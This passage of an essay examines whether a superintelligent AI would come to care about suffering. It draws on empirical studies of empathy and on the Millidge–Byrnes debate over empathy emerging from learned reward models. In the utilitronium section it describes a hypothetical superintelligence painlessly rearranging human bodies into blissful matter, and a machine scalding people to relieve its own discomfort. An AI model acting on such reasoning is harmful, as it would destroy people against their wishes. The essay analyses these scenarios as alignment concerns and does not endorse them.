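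Carl also questioned why feelings should be the only real values. Jonatas had argued that we experience them directly and so can be surer of them than of anything else. Carl replied that an organism directly experiences only its own feelings. Jonatas conceded that someone who was 100% certain of his own feelings and 95% certain of other people's might give his own 5% more weight. In the factory example, this is like setting *w* at 0.95, which would keep the bathers safe. But a machine might doubt human feelings more than we do, because it is built so differently from us. If it thought there was only a 10% chance that the bathers felt anything, it would count their 5 units of pain as 0.5, and would scald them for 1 unit of relief.

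Like Taylor's argument from symmetry, these arguments apply only to agents that already care about some experience. A paperclip maximiser has no egocentric bias for Pearce to correct. It would let itself be melted down if that meant one more paperclip, and it doesn't mind who makes the paperclips or where. The factory machine that feels pain but cares only about output has no such bias either. Jonatas accepts that a machine without feelings would have to infer from living creatures that feelings are good or bad, and that it might not come to believe in moral truths at all.

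### What an agent that cared might do to people

Suppose one of these arguments worked, and a superintelligence came to count everyone's pleasure and pain equally. It might then decide that human bodies were a poor use of matter. If the matter in a man's body supports 10 units of happiness a day and could support 1,000 if rearranged, rearranging it adds 990 units a day. The agent could do this painlessly, so his suffering wouldn't count against the plan. Pearce calls such blissful matter "utilitronium" and thinks we might become it. He adds on HedWeb that if he expected a sudden intelligence explosion in a computer and didn't want to become utilitronium, he might regard AI researchers who are classical utilitarians as a severe existential risk.

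Pearce finds it unclear why a benevolent superintelligence would want "omnivorous killer apes in our current guise" to exist. In his talk on empathetic superintelligence, he compares posthumans to parents, who replace babies with adults by raising them and aren't called baby-killers for it. The comparison fits gradually improving human beings better than it fits utilitronium. A child grows into someone who keeps much of what she has learned and loved, whereas the man in the example loses all of it. But a superintelligence that came to care about us by concluding that separate selves are unreal might not see this as a loss.

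The outcome would be different if the agent gave weight to what people want as well as what they feel, since most people don't want to become utilitronium. Pearce thinks most preference utilitarians, who want to satisfy preferences, wouldn't care whether utilitronium filled the space around us, while classical utilitarians might have to favour it. He also describes a milder possibility, in which people raise their hedonic range so that even their worst moments feel good, but keep most of their existing values. An agent with the highest regard for others' feelings could still reject this plan, because utilitronium would contain more happiness.

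## What do people with unusual pain or empathy show?

Nobody can test Pearce's claims on a full-spectrum superintelligence, but some people have one kind of understanding of pain and lack another. A woman who has never felt pain can learn a great deal about it from books and other people. A violent offender may know from experience how a broken nose feels and still injure others in the same way. Researchers have asked such people how much they think a stranger is hurting, scanned their brains and, in a few studies, watched whether people would help.

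The results bear on three claims. The first is that predictive understanding of suffering is enough to make someone care about it. The second is that nobody can care about a kind of suffering without having felt it. The third, which is closest to Pearce's view, is that anyone with felt understanding of suffering will care about it.

Many of these studies use functional MRI, which tracks blood flow to show which parts of the brain are more active. When people watch someone get hurt, some regions that respond to their own pain become more active, notably the anterior insula and the midcingulate cortex. Lamm, Bukowski and Silani (2016), in *From shared to distinct self–other representations in empathy*, treat this sharing as one of two components of empathy, along with the ability to tell one's own feelings from someone else's. But activity in these regions doesn't prove that a person feels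 anything like pain. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* mentions proposals that these regions respond to whatever stands out as important, so we also need to know what people say and do.

### Offenders who can empathise when asked

Psychopathy is a personality disorder that combines callousness and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Researchers usually measure it with a checklist scored out of 40, and often classify people who score 30 or more as psychopaths.

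In a study published in 2013, Harma Meffert, Christian Keysers and colleagues scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 other people as they watched short films of one person's hand touching another's in a loving, painful, rejecting or neutral way. According to Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013), the researchers first asked everyone to watch as they would watch a favourite film. They then showed the films again and asked the participants to try to feel what one of the actors was feeling. Finally, they touched the participants' own hands in similar ways, including slapping them, to find out which parts of each brain responded to being touched in these ways.

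When the offenders simply watched, the brain regions involved in their own sensations and emotions were less active than in the comparison group. When they tried to empathise, the difference almost disappeared. Valeria Gazzola, one of the researchers, concluded that psychopathy may be a reduced tendency to empathise rather than an inability.

If she is right, these men could share a victim's feelings but by default did so less than other people. This counts against the claim that understanding is enough to make someone care. It is also awkward for Pearce, who says that sociopaths represent other people's suffering badly. He could answer that they represent it badly most of the time, and would behave better if they always represented it well. The researchers hoped that therapy might make the offenders' empathy more automatic, but they didn't test whether this would make them less violent.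 The result makes it easy to imagine psychopathic people turning their empathy on to charm a victim and off to hurt him, but the researchers didn't show that this happens.

A review by other researchers, *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, calls the interpretation of this result somewhat speculative because the evidence comes only from brain activity. Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014), in *Reply*, discuss data suggesting that autistic people may also respond relatively normally to others' feelings when the instructions encourage it, and abnormally otherwise. Callousness isn't a feature of autism, so a weak spontaneous response can't fully explain psychopathy.

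In a larger study, *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety and colleagues (2013) scanned 121 prisoners with a range of psychopathy scores. The prisoners looked at pictures of injuries and imagined them happening to themselves or to someone else. When they imagined someone else in pain, those with more of the interpersonal and emotional features of psychopathy had weaker responses in the insula and in the amygdala, a region involved in fear and other emotions. Asking them to take the other person's point of view didn't produce a normal response, although it largely had in the Groningen study. Among the most psychopathic prisoners, those with more of these features also had more activity in the ventral striatum, which is involved in reward. The thought of another person's pain may have pleased them, but the scans don't establish this, because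 the region also responds to things other than pleasure.

In a separate study of 80 prisoners, 27 of whom scored 30 or more on the checklist, the psychopaths had less activity than the other prisoners in parts of the prefrontal cortex but more in the insula. Jean Decety called this surprising in an interview titled *Brain Response to Empathy-Eliciting Scenarios Involving Pain in Incarcerated Individuals With Psychopathy*. These experiments don't settle how much of another person's pain a psychopath can share, but in these men a strong response in the insula evidently isn't enough to produce concern for others.

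Psychopathy, which involves callousness, is only very weakly related to intelligence. Some early theorists thought that psychopaths tended to be unusually clever, as Kavish, Bergstrøm and colleagues (2020) note in *Examining the association between childhood cognitive ability and psychopathic traits*. Sanchez de Ribera, Kavish and Boutwell (2018), in *Untangling intelligence, psychopathy, personality disorders, & conduct problems*, combined 105 correlations from samples totalling 27,094 people and found a correlation of −0.07 between intelligence and psychopathy. If the relationship is a straight line, people 30 IQ points above average would score, on average, only 0.14 standard deviations lower for psychopathy than the general population. The correlation was slightly stronger, at −0.13, for antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis based largely on persistent disregard for other people's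 rights.

The orthogonality thesis is about what kinds of mind could exist, so no correlation among humans could refute it. But if intelligence made people care about suffering, we might expect a much stronger correlation between IQ and psychopathy scores than −0.07. This is a rough test, because psychopathy scores reflect impulsiveness as well as callousness, IQ tests don't measure how well someone reads other people, and human intelligence covers a very small part of the range that matters for superintelligence.

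### Caring about a pain that one has never felt

A few people have congenital insensitivity to pain. They can burn a hand on a stove without noticing, so they have to learn from others what is dangerous. If people could only care about kinds of suffering they had felt, those with this condition would be indifferent to other people's pain.

Danziger and colleagues (2006), in *Is pain the price of empathy?*, compared how such patients and ordinary people judged the pain of others. When the researchers described painful situations in words, the patients gave much the same ratings as everyone else. They were also about as likely to infer pain from someone's facial expression. But when the patients watched video clips of painful events without seeing or hearing the victim's reaction, their ratings were lower and more variable, and they were less upset.

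Knowing how pain feels seems to help people judge how bad someone else's pain is, especially when other evidence is missing. Suppose a clip shows a car door closing on someone's fingers. Most viewers have some idea how this feels and wince. A viewer who has never felt pain has to infer how much it hurts, and if the clip includes no scream or grimace, he may decide that it hurts only a little.

Some patients were better than others at judging the pain in the clips. Those with higher scores for emotional empathy gave higher pain ratings, both for faces and for painful events, but ordinary people showed no such relationship. Perhaps patients who care more about others watch them more closely and so learn more about pain. If so, their concern improved their knowledge, which is the reverse of what Pearce expects. But a correlation can't show which came first, and some patients might have become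 more empathetic because they already understood pain better for some other reason.

In 2009, Danziger, Isabelle Faillenot and Roland Peyron scanned patients' brains while they watched other people in pain. According to Medical Xpress (2009), the reasoning was that if people empathise by matching what they see to their own past feelings, those who have never felt pain would need to infer it instead. *Walking a fine line*, a review of empathy in doctors, reports that the anterior insula and the midcingulate cortex responded in both patients and ordinary people. But the two groups seemed to empathise in different ways. The British Psychological Society reports that the ordinary participants seemed to simulate the pain in a more bodily way. Only the patients' empathy scores correlated with activity in the midline brain regions that people use to take someone else's perspective.

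Both studies had only about a dozen patients, because the condition is very rare, but they are good evidence that people can care about physical pain without having felt it. Marco Loggia, a pain researcher who wasn't involved in the work, gave everyday examples in Science News' *I feel your pain, even though I can’t feel mine*, asking how people can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail, or how a man can understand menstrual pain.

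But these patients have felt other bad things, such as grief, fear and nausea. They know what it is like to want an experience to stop, and may use this to understand pain. A machine that had never felt anything bad would have no such experience to draw on. These cases therefore show that someone can care about pain without having felt it, but not whether this is possible for someone who has never suffered at all.

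### Dulling one's own pain

People born unable to feel pain have had a lifetime to find other ways of judging it. Researchers can also dull ordinary people's pain for an hour or so and test whether other people's pain troubles them less.

In 2015, Rütgen and colleagues tested whether reducing people's own pain also reduces their empathy. They used placebo analgesia, the relief people get from a sham treatment they believe is a painkiller. In a scanning experiment with 102 people, those who got this relief reported less pain of their own and less empathy for another person's pain. Their insula and midcingulate cortex also responded less. In a second experiment, with 50 people, the researchers used naltrexone, a drug that blocks the body's natural opioids. It cancelled the placebo's effect on people's own pain and returned their empathy to normal.

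In 2016, Mischkowski, Crocker and Way tested a real painkiller, paracetamol, in experiments with 80 and 114 students. Neither the students nor the experimenters knew who had taken the drug and who had taken a placebo. The students did tasks such as reading about people in pain or imagining another participant hearing painful blasts of noise. Paracetamol reduced empathy for both physical and social pain, as Tully and Petrinovic (2016) summarise in *Acetaminophen study yields new insights into neurobiological underpinnings of empathy*. Mischkowski, Crocker and Way (2019), in *A Social Analgesic?*, then tested whether the drug also dulls responses to others' happiness. They gave people 1,000 mg of paracetamol or a placebo before they read about other people's good fortune. Those who had taken the drug felt less pleasure at the stories, but it had no clear effect on how happy they thought the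 people in the stories were. The drug seems to have weakened affective empathy without affecting predictive understanding.

Later studies of placebo painkilling have been less consistent. *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain* reports a preregistered study of 45 people, with predictions and methods published in advance. A placebo gel on the right hand made it hurt less than the left, but didn't change people's ratings of pictures of injured right hands or their brain responses to them. A gel that affects one hand may be too local to change how people feel about pain in general. But *ERP Indicators of Self-Pain and Other Pain Reductions due to Placebo Analgesia*, which used electrodes on the scalp, also found no fall in how much pain people thought others were in, and only a small fall in how unpleasant they found that pain.

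*Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) measured how much physical effort people would make to reduce another person's pain. It compared 45 people given a placebo painkiller with 45 controls. The placebo group put less effort into helping, and chose to help less often when only the smallest amount of help was on offer. The study didn't replicate the difference in empathy that earlier research had found between such groups. A further analysis suggested that people's discomfort at the other person's pain explained the effect on helping, but this evidence is weaker because the placebo hadn't clearly reduced that discomfort across the group.

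*Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm, 2026) describes the reductions from placebo painkillers as consistent, which seems too strong given these results. Its finding that naltrexone affects both first-hand and empathic pain is further evidence that the two are connected. The connection is probably real but weak, and easier to detect in how bad people feel than in how much pain they think someone else is in.

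None of these experiments shows that felt understanding is necessary for care. A person who has taken paracetamol for a headache still knows what a headache is like, but may feel less when he sees somebody else with one. Hartmann's placebo group also kept helping, though with less effort.

*Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* suggests that having more pain doesn't always make people more concerned about others, even if having less pain makes them slightly less concerned. People with complete spinal cord injuries scored lower than healthy people on questionnaire measures of concern for others and of taking their point of view, and the researchers link chronic pain to a weaker inclination to help. Pain may not be the cause, because the injury also cuts off sensation from much of the body and changes a person's life in many other ways. But people who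 have been in pain for years presumably know what pain is like, so unfamiliarity with pain is unlikely to explain a weaker inclination to help.

### Feeling a stranger's touch

Pearce's model for a mind that feels everyone's pain is mirror-touch synaesthesia, in which people consciously feel something when they see touch. Almost everyone's brain responds to the sight of touch, but most people don't consciously feel anything (Banissy and Ward, 2013, *Mechanisms of self-other representations and vicarious experiences of touch in mirror-touch synesthesia*). *A new perceptual paradigm to investigate the visual remapping* puts the proportion of mirror-touch synaesthetes at 1.6%.

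Banissy and Ward tested ten mirror-touch synaesthetes in 2007. The researchers touched each participant on the face or hands while the participant watched someone else being touched, and asked where the real touch was. The synaesthetes were slower when the touch they saw was in a different place from the real one, and they sometimes reported the touch they had only seen. These delays and errors are good evidence that they weren't imagining things to please the experimenters. On an empathy questionnaire, the synaesthetes scored higher than other people for emotional reactions to others, but not for working out what others think or for social skills.

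This seemed to support Pearce, since people who felt more of what others felt also reacted more to it. But Baron-Cohen, Robson and colleagues (2016), in *Mirror-Touch Synaesthesia Is Not Associated with Heightened Empathy*, tested the largest group of mirror-touch synaesthetes yet and found no increase in empathy. They also found that the condition can occur in autistic people. The earlier result may have been a fluke of a small sample, or the benefit may be limited to one part of empathy. Either way, sharing a stranger's sensations doesn't reliably make a person more empathetic, and these questionnaires don't directly measure whether it makes them more helpful.

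*Visual perspective and body ownership modulate vicarious pain and touch*, a 2024 review, describes two compatible explanations of the condition. One is that the parts of the brain that register touch respond too strongly to the sight of it. The other is that synaesthetes distinguish less sharply between their own bodies and other people's. Pearce might like the second explanation, because he regards the boundary between self and others as an illusion that a better mind would overcome. But Lamm and colleagues treat the ability to distinguish oneself from others as part of empathy. A nurse who feels her patient's pain in her own arm still has to know that the patient is the one who needs treatment.

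Pearce could say that existing synaesthetes have only a faint and patchy version of the ability he has in mind. A sensation of touch on the cheek is much milder than agony, and we can't infer from the evidence on mirror-touch what someone who felt all of another person's agony would do.

### Pain that doesn't bother its owner

Lewis's madman felt pain just like ours but had no wish to be rid of it. People with pain asymbolia are perhaps the nearest real cases. They can tell that a pinprick is painful and where it is, but they don't seem to mind it. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* describes a patient whom Paul Schilder and Erwin Stengel presented in 1928. She could distinguish sharp from dull objects all over her body, but she was indifferent to painful stimuli and injured herself. Doctors have since reported only about 30 cases, usually after damage to particular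 brain areas.

If these patients feel pain fully, then pain doesn't automatically make even the person feeling it want it to stop, and understanding pain by feeling it isn't enough to make someone care about it. But the philosopher Nikola Grahek argued in *Feeling Pain and Being in Pain* that they lack an essential part of the experience, its unpleasantness, and so feel pain without being in pain. This fits Pearce's theory well. He thinks awfulness is part of agony, so a patient who lacks it isn't a counterexample. It would also mean that a feeling most people would call pain can occur without any urge to end it, and the designer of a machine that recognises injuries might copy only that feeling.

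The philosopher Colin Klein suggests instead that asymbolic patients may feel normal pain but have lost a more basic concern for their own bodies. Some of them also fail to react when a doctor makes a threatening gesture towards them, as though they didn't mind what happened to their bodies. On this view, pain moves us only because we already care about our bodies. A mind without that concern could feel an ordinary burn and leave its hand on the stove. If Klein is right, this is a serious problem for Pearce, whose argument starts from the claim that agony moves its owner by itself.

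We can't tell from the patients' behaviour which interpretation is right, because both predict that they will shrug off a pinprick. The medical evidence is also poor. In 1988, Marcelo Berthier and colleagues described six patients with asymbolia after strokes that had damaged the insula. *Preserved emotional awareness of pain in a patient with extensive bilateral damage* points out that the damage often extended into neighbouring areas, that the researchers tested the patients soon after their strokes, and that nobody has replicated the finding. It also describes a patient with extensive damage to the insula, cingulate cortex and amygdala on both sides who still responded emotionally to pain. Asymbolia may still be real, but nobody can say with much confidence what causes it or how much these patients feel.

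### Helping or leaving

The friend in the hospital ward could have relieved his own distress either by helping the prisoner or by walking out. From the early 1980s, the psychologist Daniel Batson and his colleagues used the difference between these two options to find out why people help.

In a 1981 experiment, 44 women watched Elaine, an actor posing as another student, pretend to receive electric shocks. After two of the ten planned rounds, Elaine seemed to be suffering, and the experimenter asked each woman whether she would take Elaine's place. Half of the women could leave at that point if they said no, while the others would have to watch the remaining rounds. To vary how much the women sympathised with Elaine, the researchers told some of them that her interests and values were like their own, and others that they were very different.

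| Elaine's interests and values | Offered to help when escape was easy | Offered to help when escape was hard |
|---|---|---|
| Different from the observer's | 18% | 64% |
| Like the observer's | 91% | 82% |

Batson reasoned that someone who mainly wants to end her own distress will leave if she can. This would explain why few women helped a dissimilar Elaine when escape was easy. Someone who wants Elaine's suffering to stop gains little by leaving, because the shocks will continue. The drop from 91% to 82% means little, since each group had only 11 women.

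Miho Toi and Batson found a similar pattern in 1982 using a radio interview with a student who had broken both legs in a car accident. They asked half of the 84 participants to imagine how she felt, and the others to attend only to the information in the interview. The participants could then offer to help her catch up with her coursework. Among participants who didn't expect to meet her, 71% of those who had imagined her feelings offered to help, compared with 33% of the others. Among those who expected to see her in class, the figures were 81% and 76%. Oster, in *Effects of Personal Norms and Responsibility Denial on Volunteering to Help*, considers another explanation, that people differ in what they feel obliged to do and how readily they deny responsibility.

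These experiments count against the claim that felt understanding is enough for care. The women who watched a dissimilar Elaine had presumably all felt pain, and their high rate of helping when escape was hard suggests that watching her bothered them. But most of them left when escape was easy. Distress at another's suffering can therefore lead someone to help only when it is hard to escape the distress another way, and an optimiser would be good at finding other ways.

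Batson calls sympathy "empathic concern". In *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (National Humanities Center, 2009), he claims that it makes people want to help for the other person's sake. In *Evidence for Altruism* (1991), Batson and Shaw reviewed experiments that tested this claim against selfish explanations. They argued that people have several motives for helping, at least one of which is altruistic.

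Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1997) argued instead that when we feel concern for someone, we also tend to see more of ourselves in that person, so helping them is partly helping ourselves. In three studies, concern no longer predicted willingness to help once the researchers accounted for this sense of oneness. This is a milder version of the idea that Jane would free her slaves if she stopped seeing them as separate from herself. It could support Pearce's hope that a weaker boundary between self and others leads to kindness, but only in people who already look after themselves. The participants only reported what they would do for friends, relatives and strangers in imagined situations, and people who feel close to someone may have many other reasons to help.

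### The brains these people share

Everyone in these studies, including the psychopathic offenders, has a brain that evolved in social animals. Babies depend on adults for years, so adults who ignored their cries would have left fewer descendants. Psychologists disagree about how much of our empathy we inherit and how much we learn, but even a child who can't feel pain grows up among people who comfort her when she is sad and look worried when she bleeds. Her concern for others could come from inheritance, upbringing or both. Danziger's patients therefore don't show that a machine with good predictions and no feelings would care about pain.

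The offenders don't show that such a machine would be cruel, either. People who hurt others usually have human motives, such as anger, greed or a wish for status, and a machine might have none of them. The human cases do show that several capacities that usually occur together in people can occur separately. A person can know that something hurts without having felt pain, and can feel distress at someone's pain without trying to relieve it. An engineer who built only some of these capacities into a machine couldn't assume that the others would follow.

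## Does modelling others with one's own machinery produce care?

An engineer might not have to build each of these capacities separately if efficient learning produces some of them together. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever said that humans feel empathy for animals because "we model others with the same circuit that we use to model ourselves", which he described as the most efficient way to do it. If he is right, concern for others might be a side effect of predicting them.

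Sutskever inferred that an AI that cares about all sentient life may be easier to build than one that cares only about humans, because the AI will be sentient too. If an AI used the same circuit to model its own pain and others' pain, it would feel something for cows as well as for people, and would need extra machinery to exclude the cows. This argument assumes that the AI will be sentient, that it will use a single circuit, and that sharing the circuit produces concern as well as good predictions.

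Sutskever said only that "there's a case to be made" for the idea. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, objected that most sentient beings will eventually be AIs, so an AI that cared about sentient life might not put humans first. Sutskever agreed that care for sentient life might not be the best goal. He added that we might not like the results if an extremely powerful system single-mindedly pursued even a sensible goal like this one.

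Later in the interview, Sutskever said he doesn't know how evolution gave people their social desires. Evolution could make an animal want food by connecting its sense of smell to its reward system, but no sense organ detects whether the neighbours think well of us, so the brain has to work that out from many clues. He wondered whether evolution had attached reward to a fixed place in the brain where such conclusions form, but rejected the idea because people who lose half their brain in childhood still develop all the usual regions in the other half. He was talking about the wish for approval, so this doesn't contradict what he said about empathy. But he feels sure that evolution built these desires in, and if it built in concern for others too, a machine that only learned to predict people wouldn't acquire it.

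### What mirror neurons show

Sutskever mentioned mirror neurons in support of his idea. Giacomo Rizzolatti and his colleagues at the University of Parma discovered these cells in the 1990s. They fire both when an animal does something, such as grasping a nut, and when it sees another animal do the same. People now also use the term loosely for any brain cells that respond both to one's own feelings and to someone else's.

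Heyes (2010), in *Mesmerising mirror neurons*, argues that these cells come from ordinary learning, not an adaptation for understanding others, and that people have exaggerated their importance. *Where do mirror neurons come from?* explains how the learning could work. When a baby reaches for a cup, she sees her own hand move. The cells that recognise the movement and the cells that produce it are active together, so the connections between them grow stronger. Afterwards, seeing somebody else reach for a cup activates both.

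The cells may also contribute less to understanding other minds than their fame suggests. *Motor Mindreading?* quotes a 2022 paper by Heyes and Caroline Catmur saying that mirror areas represent concrete actions, such as opening a particular bottle, rather than the more abstract goal of opening something. The psychology writer Christian Jarrett, quoted in The Dish's *The Complexity Of Empathy* (2013), points to patients who can no longer express emotions but still understand other people's. They evidently don't need the machinery for expressing an emotion to recognise it.

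Mirror neurons are good evidence that brains use some of the same cells when acting and when watching others act, but they provide little evidence that this makes anyone care. When a monkey sees a rival grasp a nut, its own grasping cells may fire while it still wants the nut for itself.

### From one's own pain to a stranger's

The AI researcher Beren Millidge has proposed how shared machinery could produce a motive. In *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* (2023), Millidge argues that empathy arises by default from the way mammals learn, although evolution has since strengthened it in some situations and weakened it in others.

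On his account, an animal learns a world model that sums up each situation in a compact internal description. It also receives simple rewards and penalties, such as the taste of food and the pain of a burn. To plan ahead, it has to estimate how good or bad new situations would be. It therefore learns a reward model, which predicts reward from the internal description. It can train this model only on its own rewards, because it never receives anyone else's.

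Burns are similar no matter who has them, so an efficient world model uses one concept for all of them. Millidge thinks separate concepts for oneself and others would take at least twice as much storage and data to learn. The world model's descriptions of "I am burned" and "she is burned" are therefore similar, and a reward model that treats similar descriptions alike will predict something bad in both cases. An animal with these models then has a motive to prevent another's burn, although it has learned only from its own.

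Suppose the factory machine that feels pain when it overheats has to learn what will hurt, and its world model describes each situation by two features, "overheating" and "me". Its reward model gives each feature a number and adds them up. So far the machine has received a reward of 0 when cool and −10 when overheated, so "me" must be worth 0 and "overheating" −10. Now it sees a bather in scalding water for the first time. "Overheating" is present and "me" is absent, so the reward model predicts −10, just as it would if the machine were about to overheat, and the machine stops dumping the water. Nobody designed it to respond this way, and for now the response is as strong as its concern for itself.

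Millidge's account predicts that an animal will empathise most with those who most resemble it, because its descriptions of them are closest to its description of itself. He reports that people empathise more with members of their own group and with species more closely related to us. This fits his theory, but it would also fit a theory on which evolution favoured concern for relatives and allies. The prediction also raises a worry about Sutskever's hope, because a sentient AI would most resemble other AIs.

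Millidge also has to explain why people can be so cruel. He thinks the first empathic response is automatic but the brain learns to adjust it to the context. He describes a study that measured magnetic fields from the brains of Jewish Israeli and Arab Palestinian adolescents. Both groups at first responded to the suffering of either side, but then their response to their own side grew and their response to the other side was suppressed. Evolution couldn't have specified in advance who would belong to which side, so the adolescents must have learned to respond this way. This would explain cruelty, but it also means that a learner can learn to suppress its empathy.

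Millidge also doesn't expect every powerful mind to have this kind of empathy. His example of an exception is AIXI, a theoretical agent that can look up the exact utility of any state of the world. It doesn't need a learned reward model, so it has no learned response to its own states that could generalise to ours. He says it would simulate people very well but feel nothing if it caused them distress. The standard paperclip maximiser is also this sort of agent.

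### Tofu and feta

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, thinks the mechanism is real but its effects hardly last. Byrnes (2024), in *Against empathy-by-default*, compares tofu with feta, which look similar and are both foods you can pick up with a fork. A child who loves tofu might therefore feel positive about feta when she first sees it. Once she takes a bite, her opinion of feta depends on how it tastes, and adults have no trouble liking one and disliking the other.

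Byrnes argues that the same holds for "me eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed eating tofu". If I eat the tofu, I taste it and stop being hungry. If Ahmed eats it, I taste nothing and stay hungry. A world model has to represent these situations differently, or its predictions would be terrible. The reward model can then use the difference. Each time it predicts a reward for Ahmed's meal, no reward follows, and learning corrects the mistake. Byrnes allows that a baby who likes hugs might briefly enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but says this spillover "doesn't even last five minutes, let alone a lifetime".

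In the factory example, the machine now watches several bathers get scalded and feels no pain itself. Its reward model has only two numbers with which to fit three situations. If all three are equally common, the least-squares fit gives each feature −3.3. A reward model with a third number, for "overheating" and "me" together, can fit all three situations exactly by setting the other two numbers to 0.

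| Situation | Actual reward | Prediction with two numbers | Prediction with three numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The machine is cool | 0 | −3.3 | 0 |
| The machine overheats | −10 | −6.7 | −10 |
| A bather is scalded | 0 | −3.3 | 0 |

The cruder reward model keeps about a third of its original response to the bathers, but only because it is too simple to represent "overheating that is happening to me". The same limitation makes it underestimate the harm of its own overheating. The better model avoids these errors and no longer responds to the bathers.

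The example also shows a gap in Millidge's argument about efficiency. The better reward model still uses a single concept of overheating for everyone, and it needed only one extra number rather than a second copy of its concepts. Byrnes accepts that concepts will continue to overlap, since thinking about Ahmed's tofu and thinking about one's own must both involve the idea of tofu, but he denies that this overlap will keep producing a motive. Mirror neurons can't settle the dispute, because both accounts predict them.

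### What keeps empathy going

Adults do feel for other people, so if Byrnes is right, something must prevent them from unlearning this response. He had raised this problem in the comments on Millidge's essay, using the example of chocolate. If seeing someone else eat chocolate makes me expect some, I will be disappointed every time and should soon stop expecting it.

Millidge gave two answers. One was that people do lose some empathy this way, since they become desensitised to things they see often. The other was that the brain may not treat the response as a mistake. When the reward model responds to someone else's situation, another part of the brain might check whether that person is a friend or an enemy and then issue a real reward or penalty. Seeing a friend in pain would then be unpleasant, so the prediction would come true and learning would preserve it. But this explanation depends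 largely on the part of the brain that issues the penalty. Evolution could have given people that part, but a machine would have to get it from its designers or its training.

Byrnes offers a different explanation for some leftover reactions. He still cringes when he sees someone unexpectedly punched in the stomach. If a movement in the corner of his eye has a 2% chance of coming just before a blow, it is worth tensing his stomach 50 times for the one time it protects him. A brain should therefore be slow to unlearn a precaution that takes so little effort. A false alarm that makes someone give up a meal so that a stranger can eat does them much more harm, so the brain should unlearn it sooner. One commenter similarly argued that gradient descent, which trains neural networks by repeatedly adjusting them to reduce their errors, might leave a flinch alone but would remove a tendency to change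 one's plans to avoid flinching.

Another commenter suggested a middle position, that a learned reward model automatically creates the *potential* for empathy, but keeping it requires either a little extra circuitry or the right environment. For example, in a very sociable species whose young can't look after themselves, other animals' well-being may often predict one's own. If an injury to a bather usually led to a cut in the factory machine's power, the machine's reward model would keep predicting something bad whenever a bather was scalded.

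Surroundings can maintain a habit of kindness, but someone with such a habit avoids harm because doing so is useful. Byrnes objects that people drop such habits when their situation changes. He didn't drive as a child because it was illegal and dangerous, and he started without a second thought once he was old enough. Extra circuitry therefore seems to explain lasting care better, and Byrnes thinks humans have such circuitry.

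Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes Byrnes's theory of how such circuitry could work. The theory would also answer Sutskever's puzzle about social desires. Byrnes divides the brain into a part that learns and an older part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, that steers it with mostly fixed rules. Those rules can't include concepts like "colleague" or "friend", because nobody is born with them. But circuits in the learning part learn to predict what the steering part is about to do, which connects learned concepts to innate reactions. For example, laughter may start as an innate response to mild danger in safe surroundings, as in tickling. The child's brain learns which situations set it off, and later she laughs at jokes. Concern for others might develop from simple beginnings in the same way. The essay favours the theory but calls it "far from validated in its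 details".

### Feeling something different

Jan Kulveit, commenting on Byrnes's essay, expected a different argument for empathy. In that argument, other people are the most important and least predictable part of our surroundings, and it is efficient to run their thoughts on our own brains, which are extremely good at simulating a human. Because the simulation uses some of the machinery of our own feelings, we end up feeling something similar to what they feel. This is close to Sutskever's idea, and it doesn't depend on a reward model making mistakes.

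Another commenter replied that when he turns a losing strategy game around at the last minute, he imagines his opponent's dismay very clearly, and it makes him chuckle. He doubted that a more accurate simulation would change this. Byrnes gave similar examples in the comments on Millidge's essay. In envy, a glimpse of someone else's happiness makes us unhappy, and in schadenfreude a glimpse of their unhappiness pleases us. Simulating a feeling therefore doesn't determine how the simulator will respond to it, so the factory machine's *w* could still be positive, zero or negative.

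People can also avoid simulating others' suffering. One of Millidge's commenters said he would probably be put off his burger if he had to watch how it was made, so he doesn't think about it. An optimiser could likewise switch off its model of a suffering person.

### Sharper distinctions

Millidge suggests that larger and more powerful models might have wider empathy because they have better general concepts, but adds that they might also draw finer distinctions. If Byrnes is right, the finer distinctions will matter more than the general concepts wherever the learner gets feedback. A more capable learner learns sooner that a stranger's burn doesn't hurt it, and can represent the difference. Greater capability would then weaken accidental empathy, the opposite of what Sutskever's suggestion leads one to hope.

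Millidge largely accepts this. When a commenter argued that strong optimisation would eliminate the effect, he agreed that it probably would. He had meant the effect as a natural "hook" that designers could build on, for example by adjusting a system's internal descriptions so that its concern extends to people. This is more modest than claiming that care arises by default, and designers would still have to do most of the work.

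How long the effect lasts might depend on what the agent has come to value. If the factory machine values reward and uses its reward model only to forecast it, then its response to the bathers is a forecasting error, much like an error in P, and it has good reason to correct it. But it may instead have come to value whatever its reward model scores highly. The bathers' comfort would then be part of V, and the machine would have the motive Bostrom describes to keep its goal as it is. Further training could still change the reward model despite that motive. Accidental empathy is therefore most likely to last in a system that stops learning early, before it has observed many strangers being hurt.

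A very capable system might not model others on itself. G Gordon Worley III, commenting on a reprint of Pearce's argument for benevolent superintelligence, objected that the argument relies on a superintelligence reusing its self-model as humans do. Without this reuse, he saw no reason to expect the empathy Pearce describes. Using one's own mind as a model is a good short cut for a creature with limited computing power that lives among others of its kind. A system in a data centre, with plenty of computing power and no body, might predict humans better with a model made specially for them. Millidge acknowledges this difficulty but points out that such a system would probably learn almost entirely from human writing, which could make its descriptions of itself and of people more similar.

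Even human children seem to move away from using their own minds to model others. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, says that an infant may start by using her own mind as a pattern for other people's, but moves towards representing their states separately from her own because she needs reliable predictions. She first grasps that others can want different things from her, and later that they can hold different and even false beliefs. A toddler who is afraid of the dark may at first assume that her father is too, but she will predict his behaviour better once she stops assuming he shares her fear.

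### Learning ethics along with everything else

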